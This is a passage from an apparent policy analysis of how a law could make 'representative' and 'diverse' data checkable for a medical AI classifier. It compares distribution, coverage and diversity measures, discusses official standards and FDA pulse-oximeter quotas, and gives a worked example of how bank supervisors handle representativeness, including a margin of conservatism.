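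The formula applies directly to testing, because a model's measured accuracy is an average over the test images, but it can't be used to predict how well a model will learn from skewed data. Suppose the classifier would be right on 80% of a million lesions, and the provider tests it on 10,000 of them. If lesions it gets right have a 1.05% chance of entering the test set and the others have a 0.8% chance, perhaps because blurred photographs tend to get deleted, the measured accuracy is 84%. That error comes from a correlation of only 0.01 between being classified correctly and entering the test set, which could still match the population on skin tone, age and sex.

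An inspector therefore needs evidence from outside the data set, and statisticians disagree about which kind is better. The tradition that Jerzy Neyman founded in 1934 relies on random selection, which protects against imbalance in traits that nobody thought to check, although any one draw may be unlucky. Zhao prefers to judge the sample's composition, however the researchers drew it, because truly random samples of people are rarely achievable. A provider that gathers photographs from willing hospitals does not have a random sample. A rule could require the provider to match the data set to named reference data on the listed traits, and to document how images got into the set and which ones its staff discarded.

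### When no reference data exist

A rare skin disease may have no patient register, and the known cases may come from a few specialist centres that see the most severe ones. Nobody can then say what a proportional sample would look like. A drafter can still require coverage, such as a minimum number of confirmed cases for each skin tone and each form of the disease, provided that doctors can list the forms.

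As another partial remedy, Meng suggests borrowing a plausible correlation from a similar data set where the true figure later became known. If follow-up at other clinics had shown correlations of up to 0.01 between inclusion and correct diagnosis, the provider in the earlier example would have to report a range of about 80% to 88% instead of 84%. Calculating the range requires at least a rough estimate of the total number of patients.

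There is no register of everything people have written, and for text gathered from the web it is unclear whether the population should consist of texts, their writers or the people who will use the model. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend that developers who don't know the target population state the limits of their data, test on several data sets and monitor the system in use. Where the risk is high, they suggest first running the system in shadow mode, where it produces outputs on real cases but nobody acts on them.

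An inspector can check whether a provider took those steps, but not whether the data is representative. A drafter should therefore make the steps separate duties that apply when reference data is missing, not a way to satisfy the word "representative". Otherwise a provider could meet the requirement by vouching for its own data, which is the first meaning of "representative" on Kruskal and Mosteller's list. The provider might also narrow the system's stated purpose until it fits the data, a problem covered in a later section.

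## Choosing a measure of proportion, coverage or diversity

A rule that names the population and the traits to compare also has to specify the calculation, or the provider will choose whichever one suits its data. Besides measures of proportion and coverage, the rule can use measures of diversity, which show how much the records differ from one another. The invented classifier's 10,000 images pass on some of these measures and fail on others.

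### Comparing shares with the population

Let p be a group's share of the target population and q its share of the data. For dark skin, p is 0.10 and q is 0.02. Three common measures combine the p and q of every group into a single number. In the formulas, Σ is the sum over all groups, ln is the natural logarithm and n is the number of records.

total variation distance = ½ × Σ |q − p|

population stability index (PSI) = Σ (q − p) × ln(q/p)

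chi-square statistic = n × Σ (q − p)²/p

| Skin tone | p | q | Part of total variation distance | Part of PSI | Part of chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 375 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.035 | 0.019 | 163 |
| Dark | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.129 | 640 |
| Total | | | 0.15 | 0.18 | 1,178 |

The total variation distance is the easiest to explain to a court. A value of 0.15 means the provider would have to replace 15% of its images to match the population, in this case by swapping 1,500 photographs of light skin for 700 of medium and 800 of dark skin. But the distance weights every percentage point equally, so a set with 45% light, 45% medium and 10% dark skin also scores 0.15, even though it has as many photographs of dark skin as a proportional set.

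Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether their current customers still resemble the ones they built a model on. For each group, it multiplies the gap between the two shares by the logarithm of their ratio, so a small group that loses most of its share adds a lot to the total. Dark skin accounts for 27% of the total variation distance in the example but 71% of the PSI. The 45/45/10 set has a PSI of only 0.10.

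The PSI is undefined when a group is missing altogether, because zero has no logarithm. An analyst can replace the zero with a small count, but the result depends on the count chosen. If the provider had no photographs of dark skin, substituting one image would make that group's contribution to the PSI 0.69, and substituting half an image would make it 0.76. The PSI also depends on how finely the analyst divides the population. If the provider reports medium and dark skin as one group, the PSI falls from 0.18 to 0.10 for the same images, while the total variation distance stays at 0.15.

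Statisticians use the chi-square statistic to judge whether a random draw could have produced a gap by chance. With three groups, chance alone gives a value above 6 less than one time in twenty, so a value of 1,178 rules out chance. But the statistic grows with the number of records. Fifty images with the same unbalanced shares would score 5.9, just below that threshold, while a million images split 61%, 29.5% and 9.5%, nearly a perfect match, would score 500. A legal limit on chi-square would therefore penalize providers for collecting more data. The test is also unnecessary here, because the provider gathered its photographs from willing clinics and not by random draw, so we already know that chance did not produce the gap.

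All three measures penalize surpluses as well as shortages, so they rate the equal set worse than the existing one. The equal set has a total variation distance of 0.27, a PSI of 0.44 and a chi-square of 6,664. A drafter who cares only about shortages can instead use the ratio q/p for each group. In the existing set, this ratio is 1.25 for light skin, 0.77 for medium and 0.20 for dark, so an inspector can see that dark skin has a fifth of the images it would have in a proportional set.

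The result also depends on the source for p. If another survey put the adults at 65% light, 30% medium and 5% dark, the PSI would fall from 0.18 to 0.06 and the total variation distance from 0.15 to 0.10. The provider would prefer that survey, which is another reason for the rule to name the reference data.

Even data that comes from the right population will not match it exactly. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, tested software that scores how closely the distribution of values in a table follows a reference. They split 1,000 hospital records at random into fifths and compared each fifth with the other four. The unaltered records averaged 0.876 out of a perfect 1, because the frequencies of values differ from one random portion to the next. A minimum score close to 1 would therefore fail small data sets that had been properly sampled.

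The same experiment shows that any comparison of shares can miss values attached to the wrong records. When Jung and colleagues replaced half the values in a column with other values from that column, the distribution score fell by 0.14, while the score on a separate check of whether each value was true for its own record fell by 0.57. In the classifier's case, a careless annotator could attach many of the skin-tone labels to the wrong photographs and leave the three shares almost unchanged.

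### Ages, photographs and other data without natural groups

Age is numeric, so sorting patients into bands loses information. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic avoids bands by measuring the largest gap, at any age, between the share of the population up to that age and the share of the data up to that age. The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, the records would have to shift for their distribution to match the population's, measured in the units of the trait, here years.

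Suppose the data matches the population except that 15% of the patients are 55 when they should be 45. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.15 and the Wasserstein distance is 1.5 years. If those patients were 85 instead, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would still be 0.15, but the Wasserstein distance would rise to 6 years. The Wasserstein distance therefore suits traits where the size of the error matters, but a few extreme values can distort it. In PTB-XL, a public collection of heart recordings, the curators set every age above 99 to 300 to protect patients' privacy. Each such record would add about two hundred years to the total shift that the Wasserstein distance averages, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would count it as one more old patient.

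Neither works directly on a photograph, which consists of millions of numbers with no useful order. Researchers first run each image through a trained model that turns it into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that images the model treats as alike get similar lists. They can then compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the data and a reference set, using a function, called a kernel, that scores how similar two embeddings are:

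MMD² = average similarity within the data + average similarity within the reference set − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both sets come from the same source, images are on average as similar across the sets as within them, and the MMD is close to zero. The MMD needs no skin-tone labels, and it can pick up differences that nobody thought to list, such as lighting. But it needs a collection of real images from the target population, and a provider that had one would probably have used it for training.

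An MMD is also hard to interpret. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), which presents a library of 60 data-quality measures for medical AI, reports the MMD by sex for PTB-XL as a measure of how homogeneous the records were. It was 0.17 for the full collection and 0.22 for a subset with four men to every woman. It rose to 0.33 in a third set, which had a different mix of diagnoses but an almost even balance of the sexes. A reader who took the figure as a measure of sex balance would have wrongly attributed that rise to sex instead of diagnosis.

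The reference set can also be the wrong one. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses the MMD to check that a small subset picked for faster training resembles the whole data set. That suits the paper's purpose, but an inspector would learn nothing about the target population from the same figure.

### Counting the records in each cell

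Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) define coverage precisely in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*. A pattern fixes the value of some traits and leaves the rest open, as in "dark skin, female, any age". Its coverage is the number of records that match it, and the pattern is covered if that number reaches a chosen minimum.

Suppose the rule sets a minimum of 50 images per group, and the provider has recorded each patient's sex and one of three age bands. If the 200 photographs of dark skin are spread evenly across these groups, whether the dataset passes depends on how many traits the inspector combines.

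| Pattern | Matching images | Minimum of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark skin | 200 | Pass |
| Dark skin, female | 100 | Pass |
| Dark skin, aged 40 to 59 | about 67 | Pass |
| Dark skin, female, aged 40 to 59 | about 33 | Fail |

Counted as one group, the 200 photographs easily meet the minimum of 50, but when they are split into six cells by sex and three age bands, every cell falls short. No other distribution would pass, because six cells of 50 require 300 images. With two age bands, there would be four cells of exactly 50 and the provider would pass. A rule that sets a minimum count must therefore specify the bands as well as the traits.

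With more traits, an inspector needs a systematic search. Each trait in a pattern can take one of its values or stay open, so three skin tones, two sexes and three age bands give 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 patterns. If a pattern is uncovered, every narrower version of it is too. For example, if the provider had only 40 photographs of dark-skinned patients under 40, the women and the men in that group would also fall short. Asudeh and colleagues therefore look for maximal uncovered patterns, which fall below the minimum but would reach it if any one of their specified traits were left open. The evenly spread photographs have six of these, one for each combination of sex and age.

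The list can still become very long. Asudeh and colleagues prove this with a data set of n records and n yes-or-no traits, where each record has a "yes" for a single, different trait. With 20 records, 20 traits and a minimum of 11 records per pattern, there are 184,776 maximal uncovered patterns. No algorithm can guarantee to list them all in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the data. A laptop can instantly check every pattern for a rule with three or four traits, but this result rules out a general duty to cover all combinations of everything recorded.

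The provider can also use the search to decide what to collect. One new photograph can count towards several patterns, so finding the smallest set of new photographs that closes every gap is computationally hard in general. Asudeh and colleagues offer a fast approximation. The example is simple, and 100 photographs in the right cells would close all six gaps.

Some judgement is still needed. Asudeh and colleagues want a human expert to choose the traits and remove combinations that hardly exist, such as teenagers with a graduate degree. They also treat the minimum number of records as an input, and mention a rule of thumb of about 30, which comes from survey statistics and not from any theory of how models learn. The next section discusses what the right figure might be.

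Asudeh and colleagues leave the outcome the model predicts out of the search. For the classifier, that outcome is the diagnosis, so 200 photographs of harmless moles on dark skin would count as much as 200 that included cancers. If one lesion in ten is malignant, the provider has 20 cancers on dark skin, which is below a minimum of 50 even before the inspector splits the group. A drafter should list the diagnosis among the traits. Coverage also doesn't depend on proportions. If the provider added 100,000 photographs of light skin, the share of dark skin would fall below 0.2%, but every cell that passed before would still pass.

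### Measuring variety without a population

The simplest measures of diversity use group shares (q) but no reference shares. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call them combinatorial and give entropy, −Σ q × ln q, as their example. Entropy is zero when everyone belongs to one group and greatest when all groups are the same size. Ecologists raise e to the power of the entropy to get an effective number of species. By this measure, the classifier's existing images contain an effective 1.88 skin tones out of a possible 3. The proportional set has 2.45 and the equal set has 3.

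Entropy belongs to a family called Hill numbers:

Hill number of order a = (Σ qᵃ)^(1/(1 − a))

Entropy is the limiting case at order 1, and the order determines how much rare groups count. Becker and colleagues report a Hill number of 1.47 for their set of 4,000 men and 1,000 women, which is what order 2 gives (1 divided by 0.8² + 0.2²). At order 2 the classifier's images score 1.62, and replacing all 200 photographs of dark skin with photographs of light skin would lower the score only to 1.55. At order 0.5 the same replacement would lower it from 2.21 to 1.84. A provider that reported a Hill number without its order could make the loss of a whole group look negligible.

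These measures still need group labels, which dermatology data sets seldom have. Friedman and Dieng proposed a measure without that requirement in *The Vendi Score* (2022). The calculation starts from a table K that gives the similarity of every pair of records, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. Dividing K by the number of records gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1. Eigenvalues describe how much of the variation lies along each independent direction, and the score treats them as if they were group shares:

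Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ × ln λ)

The result is the effective number of distinct records. Two identical photographs score 1 and two completely different ones score 2. Two photographs with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75, and at a similarity of 0.9 the score is 1.22. If photographs count as identical when they show the same skin tone and completely different otherwise, the eigenvalues for the classifier's data are 0.75, 0.23 and 0.02. The Vendi score is then 1.88, the same effective number as entropy gives.

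*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders, in the same way as Hill numbers. Low orders are more sensitive to rare items, while the infinite order responds most strongly to duplicates. It recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for diversity, which would also be better for a rule concerned with small groups.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also describe a geometric measure that treats each record's list of numbers as an arrow and measures diversity as the volume the arrows span. It can help a developer choose a small, varied subset. It fails for whole data sets because the volume is zero whenever there are more records than numbers in each list. For example, any set of 10,000 photographs with embeddings of 500 numbers would score zero.

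The Vendi score does not have that problem, but it depends heavily on how the user defines similarity. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) calculated the score for chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital that used two makes of scanner. They measured similarity using raw pixels, the directions of the edges in each image, and embeddings from Inception, a general image-recognition model.

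| Images in the set | Raw pixels | Edge directions | Inception embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 2.96 | 28.49 | 5.24 |
| Women only | 3.09 | 27.46 | 5.19 |
| Men only | 2.75 | 21.94 | 5.07 |
| Philips scanner only | 2.87 | 23.50 | 6.07 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner only | 2.56 | 23.29 | 3.96 |

The most diverse set was the women's X-rays under the first definition of diversity, the full collection under the second and the Philips X-rays under the third. Under two of the three definitions, a set with half the images removed scored higher than the full set. Among nine sets of handwritten digits, the one with thickened strokes ranked last when diversity was calculated from raw pixels and first when it was calculated from edge directions.

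An embedding reflects what its model learned to tell apart. A model trained on everyday photographs may give very similar embeddings to two kinds of skin lesion that a dermatologist can easily tell apart. If the model was trained on few pictures of dark skin, it might also treat photographs of dark skin as more alike than they are, so collecting more of them would hardly improve the provider's score. A provider free to choose the embedding could try several and report the best result.

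The Vendi score also takes a lot of computation because it compares images in pairs, and 10,000 images make 100 million pairs. Sourget and colleagues drew a tenth of their X-rays at random, repeated the calculation five times and averaged the results. This sampling adds a little uncertainty, but much less than the choice of definition does.

A higher diversity score did not reliably go with a better classifier either. Models trained on the men's X-rays were the best, by a small margin, at detecting a collapsed lung, although that set ranked fourth or fifth of five on every version of the Vendi score. With five training sets and 306 positive cases, the evidence is thin. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and the spread of embeddings in two data sets, tracked accuracy better. But it requires a reference set, for which the researchers used their test images, so it lacks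 the main attraction of a diversity measure for a regulator, which is that it needs no outside source.

Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident what makes a collection of X-rays diverse. The resident pointed first to the scanner and did not mention patients' sex or ethnicity until asked. A lawyer drafting a rule against discrimination would probably have understood "diverse" differently and started with the patients. One interview can't settle what clinicians think.

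Dora Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, object to this looseness after analysing the use of the term in 135 image and text data sets. Under a procedure they borrow from measurement theory in the social sciences, the curator defines diversity for the data set, chooses an indicator for it, and then checks that the indicator measures diversity as defined. For the classifier, the provider would have to say whether it means diversity of patients, clinics, cameras, forms of disease or the doctors who supplied the diagnoses. With a definition that specific, an inspector can often check diversity without embeddings, for example by counting cameras.

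Definitions still differ in newer work. Zhou and colleagues define representativeness as coverage of the features that are common in a data set, and diversity as a property of the whole training process, which covers rare features over time. An inspector cannot check for that kind of diversity by examining a data set. Diversity scores are a poor basis for a legal limit, but they are still useful inside a company, where a developer who fixes one embedding can track the score as new images arrive and may notice that 500 of them barely raise it.

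### What the official catalogues offer

The closest thing to an official list of measures is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), known as 5259-2, which has separate clauses on balance, diversity, representativeness and similarity. ISO/IEC's final draft defines the target population as the population "to which inferences are to be made". The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), reproduces the text without modification. This makes 5259-2 a European standard, but not a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

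Jung and colleagues checked which measures in 5259-2 and an older ISO standard could be calculated by software. Some measures need only the data, some also need parameters from reference data or an expert, and some depend on qualitative judgement and so cannot be automated. All six measures of balance need only the data, but they concern properties such as the brightness and resolution of images. Two of the four measures of diversity need expert judgement, as does the only measure of representativeness, the "representativeness ratio", so two experts could apply that ratio to the classifier in good faith and report different results.

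Under consistency, 5259-2 does include a usable comparison with a population. It compares the distribution of a column with a reference distribution. The standard leaves the choice of distance open, and Jung and colleagues supply a default that the user can change. A provider that chose the total variation distance could report a score of 1 − 0.15, or 0.85, for its skin tones, and one that chose another distance would report a different score. Jung and colleagues make the same complaint about the ISO measures in general, that the standards define what to count but not how to decide whether an item counts, which moves the problem to that decision.

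Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published a draft catalogue called QUAIDAL in July 2025. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), it is meant to turn the AI Act's abstract demands on data into concrete building blocks, mainly for providers of high-risk systems. According to heise online's *Data quality*, the catalogue contains ten quality criteria, among them representativeness and diversity, and 143 metrics and methods. For representativeness, the advice is to record as many relevant characteristics as possible, weight subgroups deliberately and cover rare combinations sufficiently. This advice combines proportion with coverage, and the two can conflict when a group is small. Development teams select the building blocks that suit them, so two providers could follow QUAIDAL and measure the same data differently.

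Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* describes another list of metrics, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI. ETSI's researchers tried the metrics on aircraft engine sensor readings and on a US census data set for predicting income. The chair of the committee responsible presented them as a common language for judging whether data is fit for its purpose, a more modest aim than deciding whether it is lawful.

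None of these catalogues sets a pass mark that a drafter could copy. ISO/IEC 5259-2 covers measures and how to report them, and heise online describes QUAIDAL as mainly about documentation and data management, without mentioning any pass marks. Becker and colleagues say that no thresholds exist for the measures in their library. They doubt that fixed thresholds valid for every use will ever exist, because the effect of a flaw varies from one use to the next, though general ranges might be possible. In their example with heart recordings, they obtained 16 numbers but could interpret only a few without comparing them with another data set.

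The European draft standard prEN 18284 could go further. According to its project page, *Artificial Intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, it is meant to include metrics and a methodology for assessing representativeness. To be useful to an inspector, the final text would have to name one measure for each purpose and settle the choices that the ISO standard leaves open.

### Which measures a second party can reproduce

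For the classifier, a drafter could combine a minimum count in listed cells, including cells for malignant lesions, with the ratio q/p for each skin tone. An inspector can calculate both in a spreadsheet, and a provider can see from either what it has to collect. The other measures need more instructions before two people will get the same number. For a Vendi score or an MMD, the rule would have to specify the version of the embedding model, the similarity function and the sampling method, and an official would have to update them whenever a better model replaced the old one.

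| Measure | Input needed | Reproducible by a second party? | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | Group labels, population shares | Yes, if the rule names the groups and the reference data | Counts a surplus like a shortage; small groups weigh little |
| Ratio q/p for each group | Group labels, population shares | Yes, on the same conditions | Says nothing about the number of records |
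| PSI | Group labels, population shares | Yes, if the rule also says how to treat empty groups | Changes when groups are merged or split; counts a surplus as a fault |
| Chi-square | Group labels, population shares, number of records | Yes, on the same conditions as total variation distance | Grows with the size of the data set |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | A numerical trait and its distribution in the population | Yes | How far out of place the records are |
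| Wasserstein | A numerical trait and its distribution in the population | Yes, if the rule says how to treat extreme values | A few absurd values can dominate |
| MMD | Reference images, embedding model, kernel | Only with the same model, kernel and reference images | Does not identify the group that is short |
| Minimum count per cell | Labels for every listed trait | Yes, if the rule fixes the traits, bands and unit | Proportions; variety within a cell |
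| Hill number | Group labels, order | Yes, if the rule fixes the groups and the order | The population; at high orders, the loss of a small group |
| Vendi score | A similarity function, usually an embedding model | Only with the same function, order and sample | The population; any difference that the embedding does not register |

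## Setting a threshold and a consequence for missing it

Even if the provider and the inspector agree that the classifier's ratio for dark skin is 0.20 and its count is 200, they can disagree about whether those figures are lawful unless the regulation sets a minimum ratio or count. The drafter has to choose that minimum and decide what happens to a provider that misses it.

### Why a significance test makes a poor limit

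Statistical significance seems to provide a ready-made threshold. A drafter could call a data set unrepresentative when its shares of each group differ from the population's by a statistically significant amount. With three skin-tone groups, that means a chi-square statistic above 5.99, the cutoff at the 5% significance level.

Suppose another provider has 10,000 images, of which 61% show light skin, 30% medium and 9% dark, while the population shares are 60%, 30% and 10%.

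chi-square = 10,000 × (0.01²/0.60 + 0²/0.30 + 0.01²/0.10) = 11.7

This set fails. A competitor's set of 1,000 images with the same shares scores 1.2 and passes, although it has 90 photographs of dark skin and the failing set has 900. The failing provider could comply by deleting half the images in each group, which would lower its score to 5.8. A set of 200 images with 126 of light skin, 64 of medium and 10 of dark would also pass, at 5.6, although a proportional set of that size would have 20 of dark skin.

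The test is designed to detect departures from a random draw, but an inspector wants to know how large the gap is and whether it could harm patients. A significance test can also fail honest providers when a rule covers many groups. If a provider drew its data at random and an inspector ran twenty independent tests on it at the 5% significance level, there would be a 64% chance of failing at least one.

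A limit on the size of the deviation avoids these problems. The ratio of the data share to the population share is 0.9 for dark skin in both the larger and the smaller set, so a rule requiring at least 0.8 would pass both. It would fail the invented classifier, whose ratio is 0.20, however many images the provider collected in the same proportions. The choice of 0.8 has no statistical basis, so the drafter would have to defend it openly. The tolerance should also be wider than the error in the reference data. A random survey of 1,000 adults that finds 10% with dark skin has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so a ratio of 0.9 might reflect survey error.

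### The cut-offs that banks use for the PSI

Banks already have fixed limits for the size of a population shift. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), which covers credit scoring, gives the usual reading of the population stability index (PSI). A value below 0.1 indicates no substantial change in the population, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial change. The review calls these cut-offs a rule of thumb.

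The review also summarises work by Yurdakul and Naranjo showing that chance alone can produce larger PSI values when a data set is smaller or has more groups. With three groups and an exactly known population, chance pushes the PSI above 0.1 one time in twenty in a set of about 60 records, and above 0.0006 equally often in a set of 10,000. They therefore recommend critical values that depend on the size of the data set. These suit an analyst who wants to detect any change at all, but in a law they would bring back the penalty for collecting more data.

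Fixed cut-offs don't have that fault, but 0.1 and 0.25 are the wrong ones for protecting a small group. The classifier's PSI of 0.18 would count as a small change. A provider could include only 75 photographs of dark skin in 10,000, where a proportional set would have 1,000, and still score just under 0.25 if light and medium skin stayed in their correct proportion to each other. A bank that sees 0.18 can look into why its customers have changed. A drafter could similarly set a middle band in which the provider must explain the gap, but would need different cut-offs.

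### A minimum derived from the precision wanted

A limit on shares does not guarantee that a group has enough records, so the rule also needs a minimum count. A drafter can set this count by deciding how precisely a clinic should know the classifier's performance on each group, then calculating how many records that precision requires. The result is better founded than the survey statisticians' figure of 30.

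Suppose the provider tests the classifier on a separate set that also contains 200 photographs of dark skin, and that one lesion in ten is malignant. The measured sensitivity then rests on 20 cancers. If the classifier catches 16 of them, its sensitivity is 80%, but another 20 cancers might have given a different result. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s)/n)

Here s is the sensitivity and n is the number of cancers. For 80% and 20 cancers the margin is about 18 points either way. A more accurate formula for small numbers gives a range of 58% to 92%, so a clinic could not tell whether the tool misses one cancer in twelve or two in five. Solving the equation for n gives the number of cancers that a chosen margin requires:

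n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s)/margin²

| Margin around a sensitivity of 80% | Cancers needed | Photographs of dark skin, if one in ten is malignant | Size of a proportional set that would supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±18 points | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| ±10 points | 62 | 620 | 6,200 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 24,600 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 6,830 | 68,300 |

A proportional set of 10,000 photographs contains 1,000 of dark skin and so about 100 cancers, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. For a margin of 5 points, the provider needs 2,460 photographs of dark skin, almost two and a half times as many as the proportional set contains. Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. A 5-point margin for each of six combinations of sex and age band would take 14,760 photographs of dark skin, more than the provider's whole training set.

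The provider can reach the target with fewer photographs by choosing how many cancers and benign lesions to collect. Only cancers help to measure sensitivity, and only benign lesions help to measure how often the tool raises a false alarm. If the tool classifies 80% of each correctly, 246 cancers and 246 benign lesions are enough to measure both rates to within 5 points, which takes 492 photographs instead of 2,460. Half of them would show cancer, a far higher share than in any clinic, so the rule would have to set its minimum as a number of cancers and not require the share of cancers to match the share in clinics. The benign lesions should still resemble those that patients bring to a clinic, or the false-alarm rate will be misleading.

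The precision a rule should require depends on the size of the gap it is meant to detect. The Stanford test of DeepDerm included only 48 cancers on dark skin, which gave a margin of error of about 12 points, but that was enough to detect a 46-point gap in sensitivity between light and dark skin. A test needs roughly 290 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. The drafter also has to assume a sensitivity before anyone has measured it. A 5-point margin requires 246 cancers if the assumed sensitivity is 80%, and 385 under the least favourable assumption, 50%.

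All this determines the size of a testing set. There is no such formula for training data, as Liza pointed out, but a provider with a testing set of this size can find out by experiment how much training data it needs.

### A numerical quota for pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining light through the skin, usually at a fingertip. Skin pigment can affect its accuracy. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published new draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), on the tests manufacturers should run before applying to sell one.

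According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the draft recommends at least 150 participants in three groups by skin tone, with at least a quarter of them in each group, so the smallest acceptable study would have at least 38 people per group. The previous guidance, from 2013, recommended at least ten people, including two with darkly pigmented skin. Researchers would sort participants using the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale and an objective measure. The FDA names the individual typology angle as that measure, which researchers calculate from an instrument's reading of skin colour.

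Unlike Article 10, the draft names the trait and the scale for measuring it, and sets a minimum that anyone can check by counting. The one-quarter minimum is a coverage requirement because it applies to every group, whatever its share of the population. It applies to the people on whom a manufacturer tests a device, not to training data.

Nobody can enforce the quota, however, because the draft contains only non-binding recommendations and is marked "Not for implementation". The FDA's page for the draft still showed that label in April 2026, and *Pulse Oximeters*, an overview of the agency's work on these devices, still listed the document as a draft in June.

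Copying the quota into a rule for the classifier would give less protection than it seems to. In a laboratory study of an oximeter, researchers lower the participants' oxygen and compare the device's readings with a reference, so every participant contributes to the result. In a test of the classifier, only patients with cancer contribute to the measured sensitivity. If a quarter of 2,000 test images show dark skin, only about 50 of those 500 images show cancer, and the sensitivity measured for dark skin has a margin of error of 11 percentage points.

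### How bank supervisors require representative data

A fixed minimum does not specify what happens when a provider cannot reach it, for example because a disease is rare. Bank supervisors have dealt with this problem for years. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. With permission, a bank can calculate the required amount using its own models, which estimate the chance that a borrower will default within a year (probability of default, or PD) and the share of the loan the bank would then lose (loss given default, or LGD). Lower estimates reduce the capital required, so a bank gains from data that contains too few defaults.

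Article 174 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation therefore requires the data used to build such a model to be representative of the bank's actual borrowers or loans. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, explains how it applies the regulation in its guide to internal models, whose current edition dates from June (ECB, 2026).

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, supplies most of the detail. EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), which have applied since 2021, set no numerical limit for representativeness. Each bank must write down in its own policies which statistical tests and metrics it will use, and what it will do when a test is impossible. A bank that buys data from outside must get enough information from the seller to judge it by the same standards.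 In the model-building stage, the bank has to compare its data with its current loans on four points:

- the kinds of loan that the model covers
- the definition of default
- the distribution of the characteristics that affect risk
- lending standards and the policies for recovering money after a default

The EBA treats sorting borrowers by risk separately from calculating how risky each grade is. For sorting, a bank may choose a sample that suits the purpose. The share of defaults in the sample need not match the share among current borrowers, provided that the sample has enough defaulters and non-defaulters and the bank documents the difference. The same reasoning would apply to the 492 photographs with equal numbers of cancers and benign lesions. For calculating the level of risk, the bank must keep every relevant observation, even old data that no longer resembles its present customers,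 and correct the result instead. Otherwise a bank could drop recession years as unrepresentative.

*Data representativeness* (2024), which sets out the expectations of Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), also requires data to represent a firm's actual loans and repeats much of the EBA's text. A firm that uses outside data should consider whether the data suits its own experience and adjust it if necessary.

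The ECB's guide has a section on machine learning, which it defines as models with many parameters that can represent highly non-linear relationships. This excludes simple formulas such as logistic regression. The guide says banks should examine the input data for missing values and possible sources of bias, and that it is good practice to set standards for judging whether the type, amount and source of data suit the technique. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new cases, so a bank that also uses those examples to calculate default rates may get figures that are too low for borrowers who look safe and too high for those who look risky. The ECB expects banks to assess and deal with this bias. Like the EBA's guidelines, the guide sets no numerical limit for representativeness.

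The guide also lets a bank use outside data that it cannot prove is representative, if the bank shows that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The bank must provide evidence that the model performs no worse with the data and that the estimates are unbiased. It must also add a margin of conservatism, which is an upward correction to estimated risk that makes up for weak data.

### The margin of conservatism step by step

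A hypothetical bank that lends to companies has five years of records for one grade of borrower, covering about 1,000 loans a year. On average, 2.0% of them defaulted each year. Hotels made up 10% of those loans but make up 20% of the bank's current loans.

1. The bank looks for the effect of the mismatch. In its records, 5.6% of hotels defaulted in an average year and 1.6% of other companies did (0.10 × 5.6% + 0.90 × 1.6% = 2.0%).
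2. It corrects the bias by recalculating the average with today's mix of borrowers. The result is 0.20 × 5.6% + 0.80 × 1.6% = 2.4%. This is the best estimate, with no caution added yet.
3. It adds a margin for having only a few years of data. With the corrected mix, the yearly rates were 1.9%, 2.9%, 2.2%, 3.1% and 1.9%. The average of five such figures has a standard error of about 0.25 points. To be 90% sure that the true long-run rate is no higher than its estimate, the bank adds about 0.4 points and reaches 2.8%.
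4. It adds a margin for doubts about the correction itself. The hotels in the old data may have been smaller or in different towns. The bank puts this uncertainty at 0.2 points and arrives at a PD of 3.0%.
5. It enters 3.0% in the regulation's capital formula. For ordinary company loans with an LGD of 45% and an average maturity of two and a half years, the capital required for €100 million of loans is about €10.3 million. At the original 2.0% it would have been €9.2 million.

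When unrepresentative data has biased the result, the EBA's guidelines require the bank to correct the known error and, separately, to add a margin for the remaining uncertainty. The ECB expects this margin to be larger when there are fewer observations or a shorter history, which gives the bank a continuing reason to collect better data. Ten years of records with the same spread would cut the margin in step 3 from about 0.4 points to 0.25.

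Step 4 is the weak point because no calculation produces the 0.2 points, and another bank with the same hotels could defend 0.1 or 0.5. The confidence level in step 3 is also a choice. Supervisors can challenge both, but they would be disputing a judgement, as an inspector would be with the 200 photographs.

### What supervisors found and what they fined

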